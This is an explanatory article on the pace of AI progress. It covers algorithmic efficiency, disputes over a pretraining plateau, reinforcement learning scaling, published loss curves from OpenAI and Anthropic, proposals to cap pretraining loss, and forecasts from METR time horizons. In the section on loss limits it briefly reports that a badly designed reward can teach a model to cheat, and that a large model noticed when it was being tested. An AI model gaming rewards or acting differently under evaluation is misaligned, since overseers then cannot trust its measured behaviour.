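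The period Patel and Han study begins after the Transformer had replaced the LSTM, so their result is compatible with Gundlach and colleagues' finding that later design changes brought little. But the choice of tests matters a good deal. Models trained on the Pile, a collection that includes scientific papers, computer code and patents, did worse on these questions than models trained on the 2019 text, and programming tests might have ranked the collections differently. Patel and Han also suspect that filtering helps small models most, because a large model has the capacity to learn from mediocre text as well. They add that many design improvements made larger runs possible by keeping training stable, a benefit that a comparison at fixed compute can't show.

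Using the newest text and recipe together made training about 1.57 times as efficient each year, or about 15 times as efficient over the six years. Here too, the combined gain was smaller than the 44 times that multiplying the separate gains would give.

Anson Ho, a lead author of the 2024 estimate, reviewed the evidence in *The least understood driver of AI progress* (2026), an article for Epoch AI. His best guess was that better methods and data, including those used in post-training, cut the compute needed for a given ability by a factor of 10 each year, with an 80 per cent range of 2 to 50. Together, the ranges of the published estimates he collected ran from a factor of about 1.1 to 300 a year.

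Ho found the fast rates hard to reconcile with how little designs had changed. GPT-2 and DeepSeek-V3 came out almost six years apart, and a tenfold gain each year would compound to about a millionfold over that time. He thought that better data explained much of the progress and scale-dependent methods another part, but he wasn't sure that together they could account for such fast rates. Some of the apparent gain may come from how compute is counted. DistilBERT, a small model that learned from the outputs of BERT, kept 97 per cent of BERT's performance with 3 per cent of the training compute, but the 3 per cent excludes the compute used to train BERT.

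### What this means for forecasts

Many forecasts, including Cotra's, multiply separate trends in spending, chip prices and algorithms. This works only if each trend would continue without the others. If the gains from better algorithms depend on scale, part of algorithmic progress results from growth in compute, and the two would slow down together.

Gundlach and colleagues illustrate the problem with a series of mixture-of-experts Transformers that use the same methods but increasing amounts of training compute. Their efficiency appears to grow by 63 per cent a year when compared with an LSTM's, but not at all when compared with an ordinary Transformer's, assuming the fixed gain of 2. A forecaster who measured progress from the LSTM would see a steady exponential trend and could easily expect it to continue, even though the methods had not changed.

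Figures from the first version of Gundlach and colleagues' paper, cited by Forethought, implied that efficiency rose 21,400-fold between 2017 and 2025, doubling about every 7 months. If compute had stayed at 10^18 operations, efficiency would have risen 155-fold, doubling about every 13 months, and nearly all of that gain would have come from the single switch to the Transformer. Forecasters cannot know when another change of that size will come.

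Slower growth in compute would therefore probably also slow the improvement in methods. A legal limit on the size of training runs would then be more effective than estimates of a threefold yearly gain suggest. Developers with the most compute would also benefit most from the same published method. The argument is weaker for gains from better data, which may not depend on scale in the same way. Forethought also notes that larger runs might reveal useful methods that nobody can detect at present scales, in which case past rates would be a poor guide in either direction.

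### Whether AI could speed up research without more compute

The same question matters for forecasts in which AI systems take over AI research and improve their own methods faster and faster, while the supply of chips stays roughly constant. Researchers call this a software intelligence explosion. In common models of it, the outcome depends on a number r:

r = growth rate of algorithmic efficiency / growth rate of research effort

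If r is above 1, each improvement speeds up the next enough for progress to accelerate, while below 1 progress gradually slows. Past estimates of efficiency come from years when compute was growing rapidly, so methods that help more at larger scale may have inflated them. If they did, the estimate of r is too high. After reviewing this evidence, Ho considered an explosion less likely but did not rule it out. Josephson had reached a similar conclusion in 2025.

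Davidson (2026), in *Do scale-dependent algorithms cut against a software intelligence explosion?*, replied that the argument is right in direction but that the effect is probably small. He expects AI companies to compare new methods with those of a few months or a year earlier, and compute grows far less over that time than over a decade. His example uses invented numbers:

1. In 2025 a company trains its best model with 10^25 operations.
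2. In 2026 it uses new methods and 3 × 10^25 operations. The 2025 methods would have needed 10^26 operations to match the result, so the measured gain is about 3.3.
3. To remove the effect of scale, the company trains a model with the 2026 methods and only 10^25 operations. The 2025 methods would have needed 2.5 × 10^25 to match it, so the gain at constant compute is 2.5.

In logarithmic terms, the adjustment lowers the rate of progress by about a quarter. That would change the forecast only if r was already close to the threshold. A comparison with the LSTM, by contrast, includes all the growth in compute since the Transformer appeared.

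Davidson's reply depends on how companies measure their progress, and he was guessing about that. It is also a weaker defense of values of r based on Ho and colleagues' estimate, because that estimate covers a decade of rising compute. Davidson asked companies to publish how their new methods perform at the previous year's scale.

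## Pretraining from 2023 to 2026: slow gains, reinforcement learning, then faster gains

For about a year after its release in March 2023, GPT-4 led Epoch AI's capabilities index, which combines many benchmark scores into one number. No model since has led for as long. The models that followed in 2024 were cheaper and somewhat better, but none improved on GPT-4 as much as GPT-4 had improved on GPT-3. By the end of that year, many people suspected that larger pretraining runs no longer produced worthwhile gains.

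### The dispute over a plateau

In November 2024 The Information, a technology news site, reported that OpenAI's next large model, code-named Orion, was a much smaller improvement than GPT-4 had been, and that some of the company's researchers doubted it was reliably better at programming. Within days Bloomberg described similar disappointments at Google and Anthropic. Ilya Sutskever, who had left OpenAI that year to found his own company, told Reuters that results from scaling up pretraining had plateaued.

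Sam Altman, OpenAI's chief executive, answered on social media that "there is no wall". Dario Amodei, in his interview with Lex Fridman the same week, said that people had predicted an obstacle at every stage of scaling and researchers had always found a way around it. He expected this to continue, though he admitted that nobody had a theoretical explanation for why it should.

Sutskever gave his reasons in his NeurIPS talk that December. "Pre-training as we know it will unquestionably end," he said, because computing power keeps growing but there is only one internet to train on. He expected agents, model-generated text, and more computation when models answer to take over. Neither his argument about limited data nor the press reports of a disappointing product included a measurement of loss against compute, so neither tested a scaling law.

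OpenAI released Orion in February 2025 as GPT-4.5. Andrej Karpathy wrote that each increase of 0.5 in OpenAI's version numbers had meant roughly ten times the pretraining compute. The table compares the scores OpenAI gave for GPT-4.5 at launch, in per cent, with those of o3-mini, a small model trained to reason at length before answering.

| Test | GPT-4o | GPT-4.5 | o3-mini |
|---|---|---|---|
| Graduate-level science questions | 53.6 | 71.4 | 79.7 |
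| AIME 2024 (competition mathematics) | 9.3 | 36.7 | 87.3 |
| Fixing faults in real software | 30.7 | 38.0 | 61.0 |

GPT-4.5 scored higher than GPT-4o and lower than o3-mini on all three tests, although OpenAI charged 30 times as much per input token for it as for GPT-4o. OpenAI stopped selling GPT-4.5 to developers that July.

The argument continued in November 2025, by then between Oriol Vinyals and Sutskever, who had worked together on the 2014 translation paper. Vinyals, who helps lead Google's Gemini models, said that the gain from Gemini 2.5 to Gemini 3 was as big as any his team had seen and that there were no walls in sight. A week later, Sutskever told the podcaster Dwarkesh Patel that the age of scaling had lasted from 2020 to 2025 and that AI was returning to an age of research.

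### Reinforcement learning on checkable tasks

o3-mini owed its scores to a different kind of training. Reinforcement learning adjusts a model according to how well its own attempts succeed. It works best on tasks where a program can check the result, such as a mathematics problem with a known answer or a piece of code with tests. The procedure starts from a pretrained model:

1. The model writes several complete solutions to the same problem, choosing tokens at random according to its probabilities.
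2. A program checks each final answer and gives it a reward of 1 or 0.
3. The training program subtracts the average reward from each attempt's reward.
4. It adjusts the parameters so that the tokens in attempts with a positive result become more probable and those in attempts with a negative result less probable.

Suppose 4 of 16 attempts are right. The average reward is 0.25, so each right attempt counts for +0.75 and each wrong one for −0.25. If all 16 are wrong, each counts for zero and the model learns nothing from the problem. Reinforcement learning therefore depends on a pretrained model that already succeeds sometimes, which is one reason a better base model can make it more productive.

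When reinforcement learning rewards a model for right answers, nobody has to write out the reasoning that leads to them. Models trained this way learned to work through a problem in thousands of tokens, checking their steps and going back when something failed. The reward depends only on whether the answer is right, so it has no direct connection with loss, which measures how well the model predicts text written by people.

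### Inference compute and the o1 curves

Long reasoning takes extra compute every time somebody uses the model. At about two operations per active parameter per token, a model with 100 billion active parameters needs 10^14 operations for a 500-token answer, and 10^16 if it first writes 50,000 tokens of reasoning. Minerva had already used extra inference compute in 2022 by solving each problem many times and choosing the most common answer, whereas reasoning models use it within a single attempt.

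OpenAI introduced the first of them, o1, in September 2024, with two charts of its accuracy on AIME, a competition exam of 15 problems. One chart showed accuracy rising with the amount of reinforcement learning, and the other with the amount of computation per answer. In both, the points rose in roughly a straight line on a logarithmic compute axis, so each tenfold increase in compute added a similar number of percentage points. The finished model solved 74 per cent of the problems in a single attempt, against 12 per cent for GPT-4o.

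These curves resembled the scaling laws of 2020, but they measured one model's score on one exam. That score cannot go above 100 per cent, so the straight lines had to bend eventually. OpenAI printed no units on the compute axes, so nobody outside the company could use the curves to plan a run.

When it released o3 in April 2025, OpenAI (2025) reported that performance improved with more compute in reinforcement learning, following the same trend as in pretraining. The company had increased training compute and the length of reasoning each by another factor of ten and still saw clear gains. It also found that o3 did better than o1 at equal cost and speed, so part of the improvement did not come from spending more on each answer.

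Epoch AI found that the pace of capability gains changed around the arrival of reasoning models in three of its four measures. The exception was WeirdML V2, a set of unusual machine-learning tasks in which a model has only five attempts to submit working code and cannot use outside tools. Epoch AI suggested that developers had not focused their reinforcement learning on this kind of task. If so, the gains from reinforcement learning were spread less evenly across tasks than those from pretraining.

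### Predicting the gains from reinforcement learning

Until late 2025, nobody had published a way to forecast a large reinforcement-learning run from a small one. Khatri, Madaan and colleagues (2025) proposed one in *The Art of Scaling Reinforcement Learning Compute for LLMs*, after experiments that took more than 400,000 hours of GPU time. They fitted an S-shaped curve to the share of held-out mathematics problems that a model solves:

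R(C) = R₀ + (A − R₀) / (1 + (C_mid / C)^B)

R₀ is the share solved before the training, A the ceiling that the method approaches, C_mid the compute at which half of the possible gain has arrived, and B a measure of how steeply the curve rises. With invented values of 0.30 for R₀, 0.60 for A, 2,000 GPU-hours for C_mid and 1 for B, training goes like this:

| GPU-hours | Problems solved |
|---|---|
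| 500 | 36% |
| 2,000 | 45% |
| 8,000 | 54% |
| 32,000 | 58% |
| 128,000 | 60% |

In their longest run, the team trained an 8-billion-parameter model for 100,000 GPU-hours. A curve fitted to the first half of the run closely predicted the second half. For a larger mixture-of-experts model, a curve fitted to the first 16,000 GPU-hours stayed accurate up to 45,000.

Methods differed in both their speed and their performance ceilings. Some that looked best in short runs levelled off lower than others, so a developer who compared only early results would have picked a worse method. Many other details, such as how to average the loss or normalize the rewards, mostly changed how fast a model approached its ceiling.

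The ceiling makes this law less encouraging than the laws for pretraining loss, since in the example the last fourfold increase in compute adds barely a point. A developer can raise the ceiling by changing the method, the base model or the problems, but must then fit a new curve. The main forecasts also concerned problems like those in the training set, so they don't show how much training on mathematics helps with other tasks.

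### Ord's argument about cost

The philosopher Toby Ord argued in *How Well Does RL Scale?* (2025) that these gains would soon require far more compute. By his reading of OpenAI's o1 charts, a hundredfold increase in inference compute raised accuracy from about 20 to about 80 per cent, while a hundredfold increase in reinforcement learning compute raised it only from about 33 to 66 per cent. At that rate, matching the gain from 100 times the inference compute would take about 10,000 times the reinforcement learning compute. Ord estimated that a gain comparable to a full GPT version would take about a million times the reinforcement learning compute, compared with about 100 times the compute when the gain came from pretraining.

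Increases of that size were affordable at first because reinforcement learning began as a tiny part of training. Suppose pretraining takes 10^25 operations and the first round of reinforcement learning 10^22:

| Increase in reinforcement learning | Total training compute (FLOP) |
|---|---|
| none | 1.001 × 10^25 |
| 10 times | 1.01 × 10^25 |
| 100 times | 1.1 × 10^25 |
| 1,000 times | 2 × 10^25 |
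| 10,000 times | 1.1 × 10^26 |
| 100,000 times | 1.01 × 10^27 |

The first thousandfold increase in reinforcement learning compute only doubles the total training cost, but the next hundredfold increase multiplies it by 50. By mid-2025, xAI was using about as much compute on reinforcement learning for its Grok 4 model as on pretraining, so further increases would raise its total training cost much faster. Gains from inference compute also add to the cost of every answer.

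In an earlier essay, Ord gave a reason for the inefficiency. Pretraining supplies a correct token at every position, and each carries about three bits at a loss of 2 nats. A reasoning attempt may run to 10,000 tokens and end with a verdict of right or wrong, which carries at most one bit. This comparison ignores relevance, since that one bit is entirely about solving problems and most of what a model can learn from a web page is not.

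Ord's slopes come from two charts of one model on one exam, and he held the method fixed. Khatri and colleagues found that better methods raise both the speed of improvement and its ceiling, and OpenAI's comparison of o3 with o1 at equal cost suggests the same. Ord's argument about total compute is harder to dispute. Once reinforcement learning takes half of the training compute, developers can no longer increase it a thousandfold without greatly increasing the total, and an improvement in the base model that takes less compute becomes very valuable.

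### OpenAI's loss series

On 22 November 2026 Pachocki, OpenAI's chief scientist, published the losses of the company's base models, going back to GPT-3.5. OpenAI measured every model on the same private set of code, taken from its own codebase and kept out of training. *Perplexity and Intelligence* (Pachocki, 2026) argued that most other techniques in AI harness an intelligence that comes from pretraining, and that people should therefore watch the pace of pretraining.

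机器之心's *Anthropic罕见公开损失曲线，曝光3代超强内部模型* (2026), an article from a Chinese technology news site, lists several of the values together with scores on Anthropic's own version of the capabilities index:

| Model | Year | Loss | Capability score |
|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-3.5 | 2022 | about 0.99 | – |
| GPT-4 | 2023 | about 0.91 | – |
| GPT-4o | 2024 | 0.904 | 127 |
| o1 | 2024 | 0.904 | 142.5 |
| GPT-4.5 | 2025 | 0.876 | 137 |
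| o3 | 2025 | 0.902 | 149 |
| GPT-6.2 Astra | 2026 | 0.761 | 176.4 |
| Unreleased model, November | 2026 | 0.732 | – |

The small drop from 0.902 to 0.761 applies to every token, so its effect compounds. GPT-6.2 Astra's base model gives the actual next ten tokens of a program, taken together, about four times the probability that o3's base model does.

Ajeya Cotra, who wrote the biological anchors report, now works at METR, which tests AI models. In *Interpreting a recent acceleration in pretraining loss*, Cotra and Denain (2026) fitted two straight lines that meet in February 2026. The loss fell by 0.022 a year before then and by 0.156 a year afterwards, 7.1 times as fast. They left the unreleased model out of the fit. According to 机器之心, METR put the plausible range of the acceleration at about 4 to 10 times.

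People interpret the flat stretch in opposite ways. Raschka's *Pre-training is (still) not plateauing* (2026) takes the series as confirmation that pretraining kept working while reinforcement learning got the attention. Don't Worry About the Vase's *OpenAI Shares Perplexity As Measure of Intelligence* (2026) points to the small difference between GPT-4 and GPT-5.2, released almost three years later, and concludes that OpenAI's progress in between came almost entirely from post-training and reasoning.

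These readings are compatible, because a scaling law relates loss to compute and the chart relates it to dates. If OpenAI chose base models that were cheap to run, the loss could stay flat for years even though the law still held. GPT-4.5, the one model that the company is known to have made much larger, had a loss about 4 per cent lower than GPT-4's, a small reduction for which customers paid a great deal. For ten times the compute, the 2020 law predicts a cut of 11 per cent, and the corrected 2022 formula predicts 1 to 2 per cent at about this scale. The comparison is rough because the text and tokenizers differ, but it gives no sign that scaling had broken down. Raschka would like to see the same chart with training compute on the horizontal axis, which would settle much of this.

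GPT-4.5 also affects how sharp the acceleration looks. The lowest loss to date fell by about 0.017 a year from GPT-4 to GPT-4.5 and by about 0.067 a year from GPT-4.5 to GPT-6.2 Astra, four times as fast. If the earlier period starts at GPT-3.5 instead, its rate is about 0.05 a year, and most of the acceleration disappears. The recent fall is large by any of these comparisons, but the factor of seven depends heavily on the models OpenAI released between 2023 and 2025.

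### Doubts about the measurement

Toby Ord suspected that the shape of the curve was an artefact, partly because OpenAI measured the loss on its own codebase. Recent models train with more emphasis on code, so they would predict that codebase better without having improved as much on other text. Don't Worry About the Vase thought an artefact unlikely but possible, and noted that OpenAI admits the set of held-out text is small.

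A small test set is less of a problem when every model is tested on the same text, since a difficult passage raises the loss of all of them. The more serious worry is that one company's code is an unusual sample. Its style and libraries may be closer to the training data of recent models than to that of older ones, and outsiders can't check because the code is private.

Changes of tokenizer also make losses per token harder to compare. OpenAI switched from a tokenizer with about 100,000 tokens to one with about 200,000 when it introduced GPT-4o, and it is unclear whether the published figures correct for this. Suppose a model's total loss on a file is 900 nats. If the old tokenizer cuts the file into 1,000 tokens, the loss per token is 0.90. If the new one cuts it into 900, the loss per token is 1.00, even though the model predicts the file equally well. The switch could therefore have hidden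 some improvement between GPT-4 and GPT-4o. A later tokenizer could produce the drop from 0.902 to 0.761 only by cutting the same code into 19 per cent more tokens, which a developer would be unlikely to want.

Evidence from open models makes the emphasis on code look less important. In *At fixed perplexity, open weight models improve 52%*, Ivanov measured loss on web text, code and a mixture of other material, all written after the models' training data ended. The three measures correlated strongly, and his main result barely changed depending on which one he used. But some individual datasets agreed less closely, and OpenAI's figures come from only one dataset.

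### Anthropic's curve

The best check on OpenAI's series came from a competitor. On 4 December Jared Kaplan, the physicist behind the 2020 scaling laws and now Anthropic's chief science officer, published the company's own losses. Kaplan (2026), in *Measuring model capabilities for pacing the frontier*, called loss an excellent research tool that can forecast how strong a model will be after pretraining. 机器之心 gives these values from his charts:

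| Model | Year | Loss | Capability score |
|---|---|---|---|
| Claude 1 | 2023 | 0.313 | – |
| Claude 3 Opus | 2024 | 0.295 | – |
| Claude 3.5 Sonnet | 2024 | 0.279 | 130 |
| Claude 3.7 Sonnet | 2025 | 0.279 | 140.5 |
| Claude Fable 5 | 2026 | 0.250 | 169.9 |
| Claude Opus 5.5 | 2026 | 0.243 | 177.4 |
| Claude Fable 5.2 | 2026 | 0.237 | 179.4 |
| Unreleased model, November | 2026 | 0.225 | 186.3 |

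Anthropic's loss is on a different scale from OpenAI's, so only the shapes of the curves are comparable. Anthropic's loss fell by about 0.018 a year from Claude 1 to Claude 3.7 Sonnet. It fell roughly 2.4 times as fast, at a rate of about 0.043 a year, from Claude Mythos Preview, which had a loss of 0.250 in April 2026, to the unreleased model in November. Nearly half of this recent fall came between Claude Fable 5.2 and the unreleased model.

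Two companies with different test sets both saw their loss fall faster in 2026, so the speedup is less likely to be purely an artefact. But Anthropic's curve does not support a factor as large as seven.

### Why the loss fell faster

Larger training runs do not seem to be the main reason for the faster gains at Anthropic. Sam McCandlish, who also worked on the 2020 scaling laws, wrote that most of the Claude models released in 2026, including some that led the field, each used less than 10^26 operations, and often far less. According to 机器之心, Kaplan thinks better algorithms have contributed so much that a model's loss is now a better guide to its ability than its total training compute. He suggested that a developer might stay at the frontier without exceeding 10^26 operations in a single run, although it would still need enormous amounts of compute for experiments, generated data and reinforcement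 learning.

Results from Magic, a small company, show that pretraining could be made much more efficient. *>10x More Efficient Pretraining* (2026) reports a model that matched the loss of DeepSeek V4 Pro's base model with about a fiftieth of the compute. That was about half the compute used for GPT-3. Magic measured loss in bits per byte of text, so that models with different tokenizers could be compared. Four leading open models needed 15 to 127 times as much compute as Magic's method to reach the same loss on code, research papers and mathematical reasoning.

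Magic's runs also showed the usual diminishing returns. On code, its loss was 0.246 bits per byte at about 10^21 operations, and successive tenfold increases in compute lowered it to 0.222, 0.202 and 0.194. A better method had greatly reduced the compute needed to reach a given loss, and adding compute still lowered the loss further.

Some of the gain probably came from better text, which Patel and Han found had contributed more than better models up to 2025. Deliberate investment in pretraining probably also contributed, after two years in which reinforcement learning had offered cheaper gains. OpenAI's *GPT-6 Astra* credits the model to years of research and big bets on pretraining, reinforcement learning and alignment. Neither company has published enough about its training runs for outsiders to tell how much of the fall in loss came from compute, data or methods.

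The faster pace could last longer if it comes from a steady stream of new methods than if it comes from a one-time catch-up on neglected ideas. According to *The Case Against a Single AI Speed Limit* (Lorica, 2026), Pachocki expects more new methods and thinks a burst of breakthroughs in training algorithms could come as early as 2027, with AI contributing to them.

### Equal loss, unequal ability

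GPT-4o and o3 had almost the same loss, but their capability scores were 127 and 149. Lorica attributes much of the difference to reinforcement learning. According to AI Futures Project's *Making sense of OpenAI's models*, OpenAI seems to have made its reasoning models by training existing base models further. If so, a measurement of the base model would miss everything added later. Anthropic's Sonnet models gained more than 10 points in eight months with no change in loss.

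Among OpenAI's models, the score even rose more slowly once the loss started to fall. It gained 22 points in the 11 months from GPT-4o to o3, while the loss stayed flat, and 27 points in the next 19 months, while the loss fell by 0.14. Neither measure could therefore have replaced the other. This is not evidence that lower loss is useless, because the first period included the one-time switch to long reasoning.

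METR researchers offered a hypothesis for why the loss broke its trend in 2026 while two capability indices did not. Techkoll's *METR föreslår förklaring till glappet mellan Open AI:s perplexitet och kapacitetsmåtten* (2026) reports their suggestion that models may differ in how well they use additional output tokens. Loss measures each prediction without any written reasoning, while the indices test models that may reason at length. A better base model that gained less from extra reasoning would therefore show a large improvement in loss but an ordinary one on the indices.

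Ivanov estimated how much capability can grow without a change in loss. He fitted a formula that predicts a model's capabilities score from its base model's loss and its release date, using 19 open reasoning models released between January 2025 and July 2026, with between 8 billion and a trillion parameters. At a fixed loss, the score rose by 6.9 points a year. The best open models improved by 13.3 points a year, so improvements outside base-model loss could account for 52 per cent of that pace (range 35 to 75 per cent).

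The fit explains 90 per cent of the variation, but it covers only 18 months and a small number of models. Ivanov was unsure whether it applies to the leading closed models. The effect attributed to release date also includes the effects of anything else that changed over those months, including longer reasoning at test time.

### Loss as a basis for limits

Pachocki published the series partly to propose that developers use loss, along with other measurements, to set agreed limits on training. They would not train past each limit until they had reached a milestone in understanding and monitoring AI behaviour. Some advantages of using loss are that it sums up broad ability in one number, does not max out as benchmarks do, and is available before reinforcement learning begins.

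Kaplan's main objection follows from the table of OpenAI's models. A limit at 0.89 would have stopped GPT-4.5, with a capability score of 137, and allowed o3, with 149. He also thinks developers could make the loss look worse, for example by changing how the learning rate falls at the end of training, at almost no commercial cost because customers never use the base model directly. And a limit on pretraining alone would push companies towards heavier reinforcement learning on smaller models, which Kaplan considers riskier because a single badly designed reward can teach a model to cheat. His preliminary evidence comes from Anthropic's audits, in which the company's larger models misbehaved less than its smaller ones, although the largest was also the best at noticing that it was being tested.

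Larsen, Lifland and Westover (2026), in *Analysis of limiting pre-training perplexity as a pacing proposal*, give an extreme example of how to defeat such a limit. A model that never writes the letter Z has infinite loss on any text containing one, but could still be extremely capable. They worry more that companies would keep discovering better methods without using them, so that progress would jump if a limit were lifted or broken. Current base models might also already be good enough for reinforcement learning alone to produce an AI researcher better than any human.

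They support the proposal anyway, because even a partial or temporary slowdown would provide more time. Ivanov estimates that a cap on loss could at most halve the speed of progress. Kaplan would keep loss as an early warning and add measurements taken after reinforcement learning, including how much AI speeds up AI research.

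## Forecasts from measured capability and how they fared, 2023–2026

Cotra's biological anchors forecast was based on inputs and depended on an assumption about how much compute an AI system of a given ability would need. From 2024, forecasters increasingly measured what models could do, fitted a trend and extended it. This avoids that very uncertain assumption, but forecasters still have to decide which test result would mean that AI could, for example, replace a programmer.

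### Counting orders of magnitude

One of the most widely read forecasts of 2024 still started from inputs. That June, Leopold Aschenbrenner, a former OpenAI researcher, published a series of essays called *Situational Awareness*. In the first, *I. From GPT-4 to AGI*, he argued that models could plausibly do the work of an AI researcher by 2027. He took AGI, or artificial general intelligence, to mean AI that could do any job a person can do remotely.

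He counted the growth of effective compute in orders of magnitude, each a factor of ten:

| | GPT-2 to GPT-4 | GPT-4 to the end of 2027 |
|---|---|---|
| Training compute | 3.5 to 4 | 2, possibly 3 |
| Better algorithms | 1 to 2 | 1 to 3, best guess 2 |
| Total | 4.5 to 6 | 3 to 6, best guess 5 |

Aschenbrenner estimated the long-run trend at half an order of magnitude a year for compute and the same for algorithms. Together, these trends would add four orders of magnitude over four years, so his best guess of five requires at least one of them to grow faster than its trend.

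He treated a third source of progress, "unhobbling", separately. This meant removing obstacles that keep a model from using what it has learned, such as having to answer a hard question without working through it. He thought these gains were roughly as large as the others but could not measure them on the same scale.

Aschenbrenner then compared GPT-2 to a preschooler, GPT-3 to an elementary school pupil and GPT-4 to a smart high-school student. He expected another increase in effective compute of similar size to bring a similar jump in ability, taking models past people with PhDs. This step is weak because scaling laws predict loss from effective compute, and no formula converts loss into years of schooling. The school comparisons rank the models but don't measure the distance between them, and he doesn't establish that an expert is as far from a high-school student as the student is from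 a preschooler.

Aschenbrenner admitted that the comparison was imperfect and that the error bars were large. He saw "a very real chance" that progress would stall for lack of text, though he expected developers to find a way around the shortage.

His account of unhobbling has held up well. Three months before OpenAI introduced o1, he described a large untapped gain from letting models think for millions of tokens instead of hundreds. He also expected models to master a test of graduate-level science questions within a generation or two, and by early 2025 o3-mini had about matched the PhD score he cited. His forecast for compute looks too high so far. Two orders of magnitude above GPT-4 would be roughly 10^27 operations or more, whereas most of Anthropic's 2026 models each used less than 10^26. Models gained much of the ability he expected with less compute than he forecast, which is a reason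 to measure ability directly.

### Time horizons

METR, the organization that tests AI models, measures ability by the length of the tasks an AI agent can complete. *The METR Chart and Exponential AI Progress* describes the method in three steps:

1. Skilled people do each task, and METR records how long they take.
2. AI agents attempt the same tasks, and METR fits a curve relating their chance of success to the human time.
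3. The model's time horizon is the human time at which the curve crosses 50 per cent.

The curve is logistic in the logarithm of the human time t, which can be written as

P(success) = 1 / (1 + (t / h)^k)

Here h is the time horizon and k determines how steeply success falls as tasks get longer. METR put GPT-5, released in August 2025, at 2 hours 17 minutes for 50 per cent success and 25 minutes for 80 per cent, according to tdo (2025), in *tdko's Shortform*. Those two points give a k of about 0.81 and the following curve:

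| Time the task takes a person | GPT-5's chance of success |
|---|---|
| 5 minutes | 94% |
| 25 minutes | 80% |
| 2 hours 17 minutes | 50% |
| 8 hours | 26% |
| 40 hours | 9% |

The horizon describes how difficult a task is, and the agent may finish much sooner than a person would. On this curve, GPT-5 would reach 99 per cent success only on tasks that take a person about half a minute. METR's *Task-Completion Time Horizons of Frontier AI Models* gives a related reason for not reporting a 99 per cent horizon: measuring it would take many more tasks, all of them very short, and a few broken ones could spoil the result.

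In March 2025 METR reported in *Measuring AI Ability to Complete Long Software Tasks* that horizons had doubled about every seven months, possibly faster recently, and that the longest was about an hour. In November 2026 Kinniment, Shetty and colleagues estimated in *AI R&D-relevant model capabilities are improving rapidly* that the doubling time was about 3.6 months, with public models reaching up to 27 hours on new, harder tasks. At that rate horizons grow tenfold a year, compared with 3.3-fold when they double every seven months. On the older trend, a one-hour horizon in March 2025 would have reached only about seven hours by November 2026.

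Some of the change came from the tasks, which METR's *Time Horizon 1.1* revised in January 2026. The doubling time since 2023 was 165 days with the old tasks and 131 with the new ones.

### Objections to the horizon trend

METR's *February 2026 progress report* (2026) notes that most of the original tasks took people eight hours or less. When the best models succeed at nearly all the tasks in a set, their horizons depend on a few hard ones and on the assumed shape of the curve. METR added longer tasks for this reason.

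The human times are uncertain too. METR averages the times of successful attempts and estimates a time where nobody succeeded. In *Robustness check of METR's time horizon trend*, ErnestScribbler (2026) included this uncertainty in the calculation. A consistent error in the human times, as large as the differences between individual people, could change every horizon by a factor of 2.3 in either direction. The doubling time never changed by more than 10 per cent, which makes sense because multiplying all the horizons by the same number leaves their growth rate unchanged. An error that differs between short and long tasks could still affect the trend, for instance if METR recruited stronger people for the harder tasks, but ErnestScribbler did not have the data to check this.

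The choice of tasks matters more for forecasts. METR's tasks are mostly software problems whose solutions a program can check, and METR found that agents do substantially worse when people judge their work as a whole. Its November 2026 update added tasks that call for judgement. Newsroom America's *METR's Updated Time Horizon Plot Shows AI Gains Continue on Verifiable Tasks* (2026) reports that models designed new AI evaluations for METR's researchers, who found none of them useful. The models were also worse than people at scoring philosophical arguments.

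Results from ordinary work inside AI companies are lower still. *AI agents ace 79% of training-run checks* (Udinmwen, 2026) reports that OpenAI's agents completed 46 per cent of two-to-four-hour research tasks without help, but failed three-quarters of complex coding tasks on the systems that run its models. *The Most Important Charts in AI are Wrong* (Naam, 2026) compares such data with the horizons implied by the models' benchmark scores. At 80 per cent success, the implied horizons were 33 times as long as those inside OpenAI and 41 times as long as those inside Google.

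A comparison at 80 per cent success understates the models' ability if some internal tasks are impossible, an objection that Naam addresses. If nobody could complete 15 per cent of the tasks, an agent would need to succeed on 94 per cent of the rest to reach 80 per cent overall, which it might manage only on very short tasks. Even so, an agent that often finishes a day-long task in METR's tests may fail at much shorter ones in a company's own code. Naam's figures also suggest that real-world horizons are growing more slowly than METR's. That would be a bigger problem for forecasters than a constant gap, but the internal data cover only a few months.

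### The Epoch Capabilities Index

Any single test stops being informative once models score close to 100 per cent. The Epoch Capabilities Index gets around this by placing models and benchmarks on one scale, using a formula of this kind:

score = 1 / (1 + e^(−a(θ − b)))

θ is the model's ability, b is the benchmark's difficulty, and a is how sharply the score rises with ability. Claude 3.5 Sonnet is fixed at 130 and GPT-5 at 150. Take a benchmark of difficulty 140 with an invented a of 0.1. The formula gives Claude 3.5 Sonnet 27 per cent, GPT-5 73 per cent and a model at 170 about 95 per cent. On a harder benchmark at 170, the three would score 2, 12 and 50 per cent. As long as some models have taken both tests, the index can compare two models that have no test in common.

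To determine when the acceleration that came with reasoning models in 2024 began, Epoch AI fitted eight kinds of curve to early data and checked how well each predicted later results, mainly those of the next six months. Two separate straight lines, one for reasoning models and one for other models, did best on the index, the logarithm of METR's time horizons and a set of mathematics tests. The line for reasoning models started higher and rose two to three times as steeply.

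Several other accelerating curves predicted almost as well, so the data show that progress sped up but don't determine how fast it will be in the future. One of the eight curves was a hyperbola, which becomes infinite at a finite date. It can look much like a straight line over six months, but the forecasts from the two for 2030 are completely different. Epoch AI also warned that the three measures concentrate on programming and mathematics, so progress in other abilities may not have sped up as much.

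### From trends to dates

In April 2025 the AI Futures Project, led by the former OpenAI researcher Daniel Kokotajlo, published *AI 2027*, a detailed scenario in which AI automates coding and then AI research in 2027. Its writers considered this the most likely single course of events, though their median dates were somewhat later.

The group later built the AI Futures Model, a public simulation. One of its milestones is the Automated Coder, the point at which a leading AI company would rather lose its human programmers than stop using AI for coding. The first version of the model used time horizons to estimate how much effective compute reaching this milestone would take.

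In April 2026 the best 80 per cent horizon was about three hours. As a simplification, suppose an Automated Coder needs a horizon of one working year, or 2,000 hours. The horizon would then have to double about 9.4 times.

| Assumption | Months needed | Date |
|---|---|---|
| Every doubling takes 5.5 months | 52 | August 2030 |
| Every doubling takes 4 months | 38 | mid-2029 |
| As above, but the requirement is three years | 44 | December 2029 |
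| The next doubling takes 4 months, each later one 10% less | 25 | May 2028 |

Under the last assumption, the horizon becomes infinite after 40 months. A forecaster who assumes shrinking doubling times therefore gets an early date almost regardless of how long a horizon they require. Such growth is possible, since a person who can manage a five-year project can probably manage a ten-year one, but the existing data aren't enough to determine how quickly the doubling times shrink.

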